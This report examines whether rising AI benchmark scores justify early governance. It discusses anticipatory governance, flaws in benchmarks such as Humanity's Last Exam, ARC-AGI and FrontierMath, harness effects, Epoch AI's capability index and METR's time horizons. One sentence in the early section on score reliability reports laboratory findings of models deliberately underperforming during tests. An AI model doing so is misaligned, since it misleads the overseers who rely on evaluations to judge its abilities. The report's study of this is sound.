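# AI capability trends as a reason to prepare early: measurement, strength of evidence and governance

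## The argument from capability trends to early preparation

Developers and outside researchers regularly test what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, and scores on many of these tests have risen fast. From this, many researchers, company leaders and officials conclude that governments and developers should prepare for much more capable systems before they exist. This is the argument from capability trends. It reflects a concern, decades older than modern AI, that a society may understand a new technology only once it is hard to control.

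The changed publishing schedule of the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, is a simple example. The report grew out of a mandate from world leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and its advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The first edition appeared in January 2025. An early update came out that October because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a yearly publication could no longer keep pace with a field in which significant changes take months and sometimes weeks. A second update followed in November, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the next February, narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

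The October update contains no policy recommendations. But its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its two lead writers made the whole argument in an opinion article of a few pages published the same day, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025).

### The four steps and their weak points

In general form the argument goes like this:

1. A measurement shows that an AI system has some ability.
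2. Repeated measurements, on newer and newer systems, show that the ability is growing.
3. The growth will continue, at least for long enough to matter.
4. So people should prepare now for the systems that would result.

As evidence of progress, Bengio and colleagues cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts in over 100 fields. The share that leading systems answered correctly had risen from about 5% at the start of 2025 to about 25%. Bengio and colleagues judged that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off, and closed by asking whether societies would expand their capacity to evaluate, govern and adapt to these systems.

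A score can overstate or understate a model's ability. It is too high when the training data contains test questions, a problem known as contamination, or when the model has mastered one form of question and little else. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that some models' scores dropped by as much as 65% when testers rephrased the questions. A score is too low when testers give the model poor tools or too little computing time. A few laboratory demonstrations have also found models that underperform during tests, though only under particular conditions.

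Even sound scores form a trend only if they measure the same thing, and the trend then depends on the starting date. The update compared a score of about 26% on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025 with scores under 5% for models from early 2024. The opinion article started from about 5% at the beginning of 2025. The end point is nearly the same, but the later start gives a slope roughly twice as steep. Both figures are correct, since most of the rise seems to have come late. Tests also have ceilings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, leading models went from about 75% to 85% in the same period. Their error rate fell by two fifths, a larger improvement than the ten-point rise suggests. Once the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them (saturation), it stops measuring progress.

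Anyone projecting a trend assumes that whatever drove the past gains will keep working. Bengio and his co-authors observed that the gains of 2025 had come largely without bigger training runs, and took this as a sign that other clever techniques remain to be found. That inference is reasonable, but progress could also slow, because a new training method may produce a burst of improvement that can't be repeated. One year of data is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. The projection also has to measure the right ability. Rising scores on exam questions support a forecast of future exam scores, but a forecast that AI will be able to run a laboratory, for example, needs a further argument.

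Someone could accept all of this and still decline to prepare. The new abilities might go unused, do no damage, or do damage that the preparations don't address, and the money and attention have other uses. But even a modest chance of much more capable systems may justify a cheap measure with a long lead time, though it may not justify an expensive or irreversible one. Researchers use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

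### Capability and its neighbours

Bengio and colleagues use "capabilities" to mean which tasks an AI system can do and how well it does them. Three kinds matter most here. Reasoning is working through a problem in steps to a correct conclusion, such as proving a result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Several models solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025 under competition-like conditions. Scientific task performance is doing the work that research involves, such as finding out why a virology protocol has failed. Autonomous action is pursuing a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, such as locating a bug in a software project, changing the code, running the tests and trying again if they fail.

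An AI system can have a capability and still be unreliable. In the year of the olympiad result, the best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks in a customer-service simulation that specialists had mostly judged realistic. Adoption is also separate from capability, and people may adopt tools they don't trust. In a large 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily, while 47% of respondents said they somewhat or highly mistrusted them. A capability is not in itself a harm, either. One study that the update cites found that language models could troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts it tested. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was still significant debate about whether such models would substantially help a realistic attacker, because building a weapon involves much more than troubleshooting.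 So a trend in capability is evidence about reliability, adoption or harm only with extra premises about use, circumstances and defences.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so the models in this class change from month to month. An agent is a model with tools that takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. Testers always run a model inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. They also put more or less effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the best the model can do. For example, they may improve the prompt, give the model more time to reason, or sample many answers and keep the most common one. The harness and the elicitation can change the score considerably without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues report that the top model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty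 problems on one coding test and none of the hard ones, but that model had no external tools, and a different harness might have changed the result.

Tasks also differ in how people find out whether the work is good. In a checkable task, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, a quick, automatic procedure can confirm success. In a judgment task, the standard of success is ill-defined or takes a long time to apply. Choosing a research direction is the usual example, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good, and people may still disagree. The distinction matters because of how developers now train their models.

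### Training on checkable answers

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers then use reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, and a program checks the answer. Training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and over many rounds the share of accepted answers rises. No one has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. For maths problems in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an influential early example from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model puts its final answer in a marked box and a rule-based grader compares it with the correct one. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a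 survey since extended to cover the system, DeepSeek first trained a version on such rule-based rewards alone. That version reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company added further rounds of training and used learned judgments of helpfulness and safety only in the last stage.

The method needs a checker, which exists only for some kinds of work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. For agents, the checker often has to be purpose-built. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that operates computer programs through their screens. Every training task had to come with an evaluator R such that R(starting state) = 0 and R(completed state) = 1. Writing these tasks by hand was laborious because the instruction, set-up and evaluator all have to agree, so the developers automated the work.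 They still needed a separate stage to check whether the evaluator matched the instruction. Where no checker exists, developers rely on human preferences, which are noisier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the two methods as complementary because automatic rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Progress should therefore be faster on checkable tasks than on tasks that require judgment.

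Models mostly improve on the kinds of task they train on, but the gains can spread to other kinds. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes training a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems with an automatic checker. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 71.6 to 79.8. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, rose from 26.5 to 64.2, although the training contained no chat. Its score on GPQA, a set of science questions with checkable answers, stayed at 43.4. Some of the chat gain may come from a low starting point, because a base model has had little practice in answering people. Writing a good chat reply is also still a long way from choosing a research direction.

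The tasks that are easiest to check are also the easiest to train on and to turn into tests. Progress is therefore measured most often where it is likely to be fastest. A forecaster who extends these trends to AI in general will tend to overestimate progress on tasks that require judgment, unless abilities carry over from the easily checked tasks.

### Anticipatory governance

Most of the literature on preparing for a technology before its effects are clear is about technologies other than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the problem its standard form in 1980. While a technology is young, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". More research would not fully remove this ignorance because, according to *Social Control of Technological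 Risks*, many effects become evident only after people have deployed a technology, scaled it up and built their institutions around it. Capability testing reduces the ignorance somewhat by providing information about a system before release, but the dilemma remains because measuring what a system can do does not establish what harm it will cause.

Collingridge thought there were ways around the dilemma, and much of his work is about them. Genus and Stirling (2018) argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage too little with the rest of his work. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily correct, technologies that tolerate error, and a range of options so that society doesn't depend on a single one. These remedies don't require anyone to know which harm is coming.

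The political scientist David Guston built on this tradition. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) he describes anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The idea grew out of American nanotechnology policy. A 2003 law required research into the field's social side, and the National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University, which Guston wrote about in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010). He names three capacities that he thinks must work together. Foresight means setting out several plausible futures for people to discuss. Engagement means involving the public, as when the centre ran a citizens' forum on human enhancement at six US sites in 2008. Integration means having social scientists work alongside natural scientists and engineers.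 In one case, a scenario workshop about a device for diagnosing disease before symptoms appear led the researchers to change the focus of their work.

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) turned the approach into advice for governments. It has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (scanning for new technologies and assessing them), engagement with those affected, regulation that adapts, and international cooperation. Its stated aim is to move from managing a technology's risks to "getting ahead" of its development. How the elements apply depends on how developed a technology is. For AI, where principles and some regulation already exist, the OECD suggests the work may be more about filling gaps and coordinating.

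Guston insists that anticipation differs from prediction. In *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?* (2012) he contrasts two chemists. Michael Polanyi held that science is unpredictable and therefore cannot be steered. Frederick Soddy spoke and wrote about the uses of atomic energy decades before the bomb, without knowing what mechanism could release it, and by 1914 he was warning his students that such research could serve evil as well as good. For Guston, Soddy was right to take a plausible outcome seriously and discuss it in public, and would have been right even if the bomb had never worked. The argument from capability trends depends more on forecasting than this, since its third step is that growth will continue. But if the trend only has to make much more capable systems plausible enough to plan for, alongside futures in which progress slows, the argument can hold despite considerable doubt about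 the projection, though it no longer supports any particular date.

Strict precaution holds a technology back until there is adequate evidence that it is safe, and some campaigners asked for a moratorium on nanotechnology research on those terms. Guston places anticipatory governance between "doing" and "banning", where the tools include licences, liability rules, standards, testing regimes and codes of conduct. Unlike strict precaution, this approach lets development continue while governments put those tools in place. Some finding may still justify a moratorium, but its drawbacks are immediate, so its advocates need stronger evidence than someone who proposes a testing regime.

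## Tests of reasoning and science with checkable answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so testers can compare many models on the same problems. Much of the evidence that AI systems are improving comes from benchmarks. Most use checkable tasks, because a program can then mark thousands of answers at little cost.

### How testers build a benchmark

Humanity's Last Exam is the set of expert questions that Bengio and colleagues cited. Phan, Gatti and colleagues explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that the organisers attracted nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, with $500,000 in prizes and the offer of co-authorship. Each question had to have one short answer that specialists would accept and that a web search wouldn't quickly find. One published question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a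 verse of a psalm in Hebrew and asks for all the closed syllables.

A question went forward only if several leading models failed it, although one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve their questions, and the final public exam has 2,500 questions.

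The filter pushes the first scores towards zero. GPT-4o was one of the filtering models, so it scored 2.7% partly because the organisers had removed the questions it could answer. An equally able model with different gaps in its knowledge would have scored higher. Some of the early rise on such a test therefore comes from how the questions were selected. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

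The exam's testers ask each model for an explanation, a final answer and a level of confidence. A second language model compares the answer with the reference answer, accepting equivalent forms, and the score is the percentage of matches. Models usually reported high confidence in their wrong answers, and the calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was above 70% for every model in the first round.

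Scores usually count one attempt per question, which can hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks were grouped into families of four similar ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% of tasks right on a single attempt, but on average they got all four tasks right in only 85.8% of families. Much of that gap is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right about 89% of the time. The gap still matters to anyone relying on a model for a long chain of steps.

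Test makers also try to keep some questions secret to guard against contamination. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has a private set. A model that does much worse on the private questions than on the published ones has probably memorised some of the published ones.

Test questions are hard to keep completely secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, therefore keeps two hidden sets. Its account of the newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 55 semi-private tasks for commercial models, which carry a small risk of leaking, and 55 fully private tasks for a competition. The foundation publishes only 25 other tasks, as a demonstration.

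### Scores at launch and since

When Humanity's Last Exam launched in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, and o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of that year. This was slightly too optimistic. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives the record on 12 February 2026 as 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 61.4% in *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, where the testing company Artificial Analysis reports its own runs. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. That seems high, because the exam's organisers estimate from their audits that experts dispute 15.4% of the reference answers.

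FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

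The ARC-AGI tests require no specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2 the model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about five minutes per task on average. The ARC Prize Foundation tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two people solved. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best models scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the foundation treats anything under 5% as noise. One of those models, OpenAI's o3, scored 53% on the easier first version of the test. The winning team in the foundation's 2025 competition reached 24% with a small model. By March 2026 the foundation regarded frontier models' progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that they were good at this type of reasoning.

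In ARC-AGI-3 the tasks are small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to find them out by trying things. The score depends on how many actions this takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

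The score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring penalizes blind search, which the top two entries in a preview contest partly relied on. Later levels count more than early ones.

An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore differs from the share of games a model can finish. A model that completed only the first of five levels in every game, using twice as many actions as the human baseline, would score 1.7%. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation reported 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. A model would score 62.7% if it finished every level with about a quarter more actions than the human baseline.

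The foundation calls the games 100% solvable by humans because it only considered games that at least two out of ten members of the public had completed in full. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, which leaves out those who got stuck. A typical member of the public would score well below 100%, so 62.7% may not be far from an ordinary person's score.

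All of these tests have short answers or clear winning conditions, which leaves out most scientific work. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on their exam would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously. Tests of professional and scientific work are newer, and the scores are lower. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a test from the commercial newsletter SemiAnalysis, covers biology, materials science, chip design and AI research, as well as finance and law. The best model's reported score is 12%. This is only weak evidence of a lasting limit, because scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 started lower and that test lasted 14 months.

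### Faulty questions and familiar ones

Some reference answers are wrong, partly because checking them is as hard as writing them. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes. The organisers later had specialists work through samples of 200 questions, and estimated that 15.4% of questions were disputed. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. Some of these disputes reflect disagreement in the field, or one reviewer's ignorance of an old paper, rather than an error in the exam.

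Epoch AI found more serious flaws in FrontierMath. Its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answer keys mostly lower the scores of strong models, which may solve a problem and get no credit. Weak models would have failed it anyway. These errors can therefore make progress appear to level off near the top of the score range.

OpenAI found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to check a model's repairs to real software. In an audit released in February 2026, the company examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower scores, while training on the problems raises them, and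 a model that scores far above 84% may do so because it saw the expected repairs in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

Hidden questions protect a benchmark against memorised answers, but not against practice on questions of the same type. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve puzzles in the style of the test, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, very little in the hidden set would be new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether developers intended it or not. It cites as evidence the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither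 the colours nor the test.

That shows that the model was familiar with the puzzles, which have been online for years, but not how much this raised the score. Only the developer could find that out. The foundation responded by making the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the published ones. Developers can still train on their own games of the same general type, so some of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% may come from practice. If so, the score overstates how well the model would cope with something really new, although being able to apply practice to unfamiliar games is itself useful.

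### The harness

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 from the same day in September 2026. It scored 62.7% in the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models.

A gap like this is to be expected in a game that produces a new 64-by-64 grid every turn. The record of past moves soon fills the model's input space, and the model can't learn from moves that are no longer in its input. Researchers at Duke University had already built a harness that let a model write small programs to search its own history. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on one of the published games but stayed at 0.0% on another game. The foundation concluded that scores obtained with a specially built harness reflect its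 builders' ingenuity as well as the model's, so its leaderboard at launch used no such harness.

Whether that is the right choice depends on the test's purpose. The lower score better shows how the models compare. But users and attackers will run models with the best software they can get, so the higher score is more useful to anyone preparing for what AI systems can do. The boundary between a model and the software around it also shifts over time. The foundation itself expects companies to build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and became part of the model.

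Simpler differences in set-up also cause confusion. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that the exam's official leaderboard leaves out models that use tools such as web search, and that people often confuse scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part. A trend line that mixes scores from different set-ups can rise even if no model has improved.

### One scale for many tests

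Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short for a long trend. Its answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins many tests into one scale. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the statistics behind school examinations that have to be comparable from year to year. It estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, from the equation

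score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the ability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose that α is 1 for two tests. Model A scores 50% on the first test and 12% on the second, which makes the second test two units harder. Model B has taken only the second test and scores 50%. Model B must then be two units more able than Model A, and the equation predicts that it would score 88% on the first test. This comparison is possible because Model A took both tests. In practice the scores never fit perfectly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all of them.

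The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a forecasting test to four measures. Two are the Capabilities Index and the time horizon, which the research organisation METR estimates from tasks that it has timed people on. The other two are indices that Epoch AI made, one from mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight different curves to the data up to a certain date and checked how well each curve predicted the scores of the following months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the exercise. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity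 at a finite date.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Overall, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for models without the reasoning training that spread from 2024 and one for models with it. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the data doesn't establish how fast future progress will be. The result held up when Epoch AI prepared the data in different ways, such as by using only the major releases of three companies.

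WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change of pace.

The three measures on which progress sped up overlap. Both the Capabilities Index and the mathematics index include FrontierMath and a mock olympiad-style exam, and all three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that companies have deliberately worked on these subjects, where answers are easy to check. The finding is therefore good evidence that progress in programming and mathematics sped up from about 2024, but much weaker evidence that it did so in work whose quality is hard to check.

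### Do the units mean anything?

Saying that progress is steady or speeding up requires a scale on which every step represents the same amount of ability. Probably no scale of AI capability meets this requirement. A percentage score doesn't, because some questions on a test are harder than others. The Capabilities Index has regular units, but they come from the S-shaped curve in its equation. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a test counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. Treating these rises as equal is an assumption, because another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

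The choice of scale can change the whole picture of progress. Take a model with an index of 150 that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person one hour. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year, and that each doubling of the 80% time horizon takes about five points, which is close to the recent pace. The same progress then looks like this:

| | Capabilities Index | 80% time horizon |
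|---|---|---|
| Now | 150 | 1 hour |
| After one year | 165 | 8 hours |
| After two years | 180 | 64 hours |

The index rises in a straight line, while the time horizon doubles three times a year. Readers will expect steady improvement if they see only the index and explosive growth if they see only the time horizon, even though they don't disagree about anything that has been measured.

The hours in the second column are a real unit, unlike index points, but they measure time rather than ability, so the unit alone is not a reason to trust that column more. If an apprentice needs a month to build a staircase that a master carpenter finishes in two days, few people would conclude that the master has fifteen times the ability. The time that people need may grow very quickly as tasks get harder, in which case a steady gain in ability would produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

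The objection also applies to claims about acceleration. A straight line on the index means equal gains in a unit defined by Epoch AI's equation. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth, and an acceleration means even faster growth. A gradual upward bend on one scale can be a straight line on another. A sudden change of slope is harder to dismiss, because no smooth change of scale will remove it. However, a scale that combines easy and hard tests may itself have a kink. If the reasoning tests introduced around 2024 separate models more sharply than older tests, or happen to suit the new reasoning models, the index could show a larger change of pace than the real one. The time horizon also combines several sets of tasks and might have the same fault, which would explain why the two measures agree.

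These problems don't change the order of the models. A model that beats another on most tests is very probably better at that kind of work, whatever the spacing between them on the scale. If the index has risen steadily, it is also reasonable to predict next year's index, so long as nobody treats the number as a quantity of intelligence. Most decisions that governments and companies face don't require a scale with equal units, because they depend on whether a model can do a particular task, such as finding flaws in software without help.

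The speed at which tests saturate also remains meaningful, since it is measured in calendar months. AI systems took about five years to do well on the first ARC-AGI test, from 2019. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 5% to near the maximum in 14 months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in comparable conditions rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. Test design affects these times, because a test whose questions are all just too hard for current models will saturate quickly once models improve a little. But Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 were intended to stay difficult for a long time.

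### The cost of tests that models still fail

A benchmark can show what a model cannot do only while the model fails it. Once the model passes, the result gives only a lower bound on its ability. A developer who wants to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper bound, and so needs tests the model fails.

Such tests are becoming expensive. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation set up a small game studio and wrote its own software engine. It brought 486 people to a test centre in San Francisco and paid each of them at least $115 per session, or more than $55,000 in total before bonuses for solved games. Running one frontier model through the full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Tests with longer tasks cost even more, because people have to do the tasks first to provide a human comparison. For example, if a test has 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours,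 and two specialists do each task, the human comparison alone takes 3,200 hours of work, which costs $480,000 at $150 an hour.

New tests also take time to build. The ARC Prize Foundation released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025 and the full test in March 2026, and in September that year a model scored 99.9% in the most favourable harness. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis's description of its methods, already lists Humanity's Last Exam among older tests, and the current index uses a version called HLE-Diamond. Open mathematical problems are one alternative because they have no known answers to leak, but each stops being a fresh test once somebody solves it.

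A model can have more ability than a very low score on a difficult test suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a game that it could play almost perfectly with better software around it. Before ruling out an ability, testers have to make a serious attempt to bring it out, which adds to the cost of the test.

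## Tasks measured by how long they take people

A percentage score means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions. METR, a non-profit research group, instead measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR estimates that the model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is one of the best-known pieces of evidence that AI capabilities are growing exponentially.

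### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for a graphics processor takes about eight hours, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

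Each task has to be a single piece of work. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR excludes failed attempts, and in the 2025 study people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks from HCAST, the largest of the study's three task sets. Where METR has no reliable timing, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

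METR then runs each model as an agent six times per task, and a program marks each run as a success or failure. The agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by the time people need, not how long an agent can work alone.

To combine the results, METR fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's probability of success on a task that takes people a time t. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is measured in logits and is zero when p is 50%. The number α reflects the model's ability, and the log-odds fall by β logits each time the task length doubles. Epoch AI's index uses the same S-shaped curve, but with an estimated difficulty in place of human time. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a long series of crossword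 puzzles, for example, doesn't dominate the result.

The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are zero, and the 80% horizon is the value at which they are log 4, or about 1.39. Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR uses the release dates only in this step. It therefore observed exponential growth rather than assuming it, as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

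### What a 12-hour horizon means

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. Going from 70 minutes to 12 hours takes log₂(720/70) ≈ 3.36 doublings, and over that distance the log-odds fall from 1.39 to zero. The slope β is therefore 1.39/3.36, or about 0.41 logits per doubling, and the curve gives these predictions:

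| Time the task takes people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 12 hours. It should fail almost half of the tasks that take a person eight hours and still complete about a third of those that take a full working week.

The same arithmetic puts the horizon for 99% success at 19 seconds. The log-odds of 99% are 4.60, which corresponds to a horizon about 11.1 doublings below the 12-hour point. Taken literally, this figure means that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail more than one in a hundred tasks that take a person half a minute.

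That figure is unreliable because it depends on the far end of a curve that METR fitted mainly to describe the middle. If the scorers for two in a hundred short tasks reject correct answers, no model can reach 99%, however capable it is. For reasons like this, METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. An accurate estimate would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

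The shape of the curve is also a choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) describes it as a convenient form, not an account of how a model's reasoning fails. The paper also tries a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time, and both curves rank the models similarly on its mathematics problems. An exponential curve through the same 12-hour point would put the 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about ten minutes instead of 19 seconds. It describes this model worse, because it would also put the 80% horizon at almost four hours, but the comparison shows that the data leaves horizons at high reliability very uncertain.

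Even the 12-hour estimate is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to bracket the model's ability, as Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), but Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the specific number literally.

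### The series from March 2025 to May 2026

In the 2025 study, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, though they noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

By January 2026 too few tasks were hard enough for the newest models, so METR released an enlarged version called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks down into 157 from HCAST, five research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench, and 66 software actions that take under a minute. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of these 31 had usable timings from people, and the other lengths were estimates.

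| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had not retested the oldest models, so the top figure in the right-hand column uses their original estimates. The figures below it show faster growth on the new suite. The models had not changed, but estimates for older ones fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimated horizon of the first GPT-4, for instance, fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had also moved to new testing software, but this had a smaller effect.

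The estimated doubling time depends more on the trend's starting date than on the task suite. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year; with one of 89 days, it grows about 17-fold. The faster figure describes recent progress better if the pace changed in 2024, as Epoch AI's forecasting test suggests. But it is based on fewer than a dozen models, and the newest of them have the least certain horizons.

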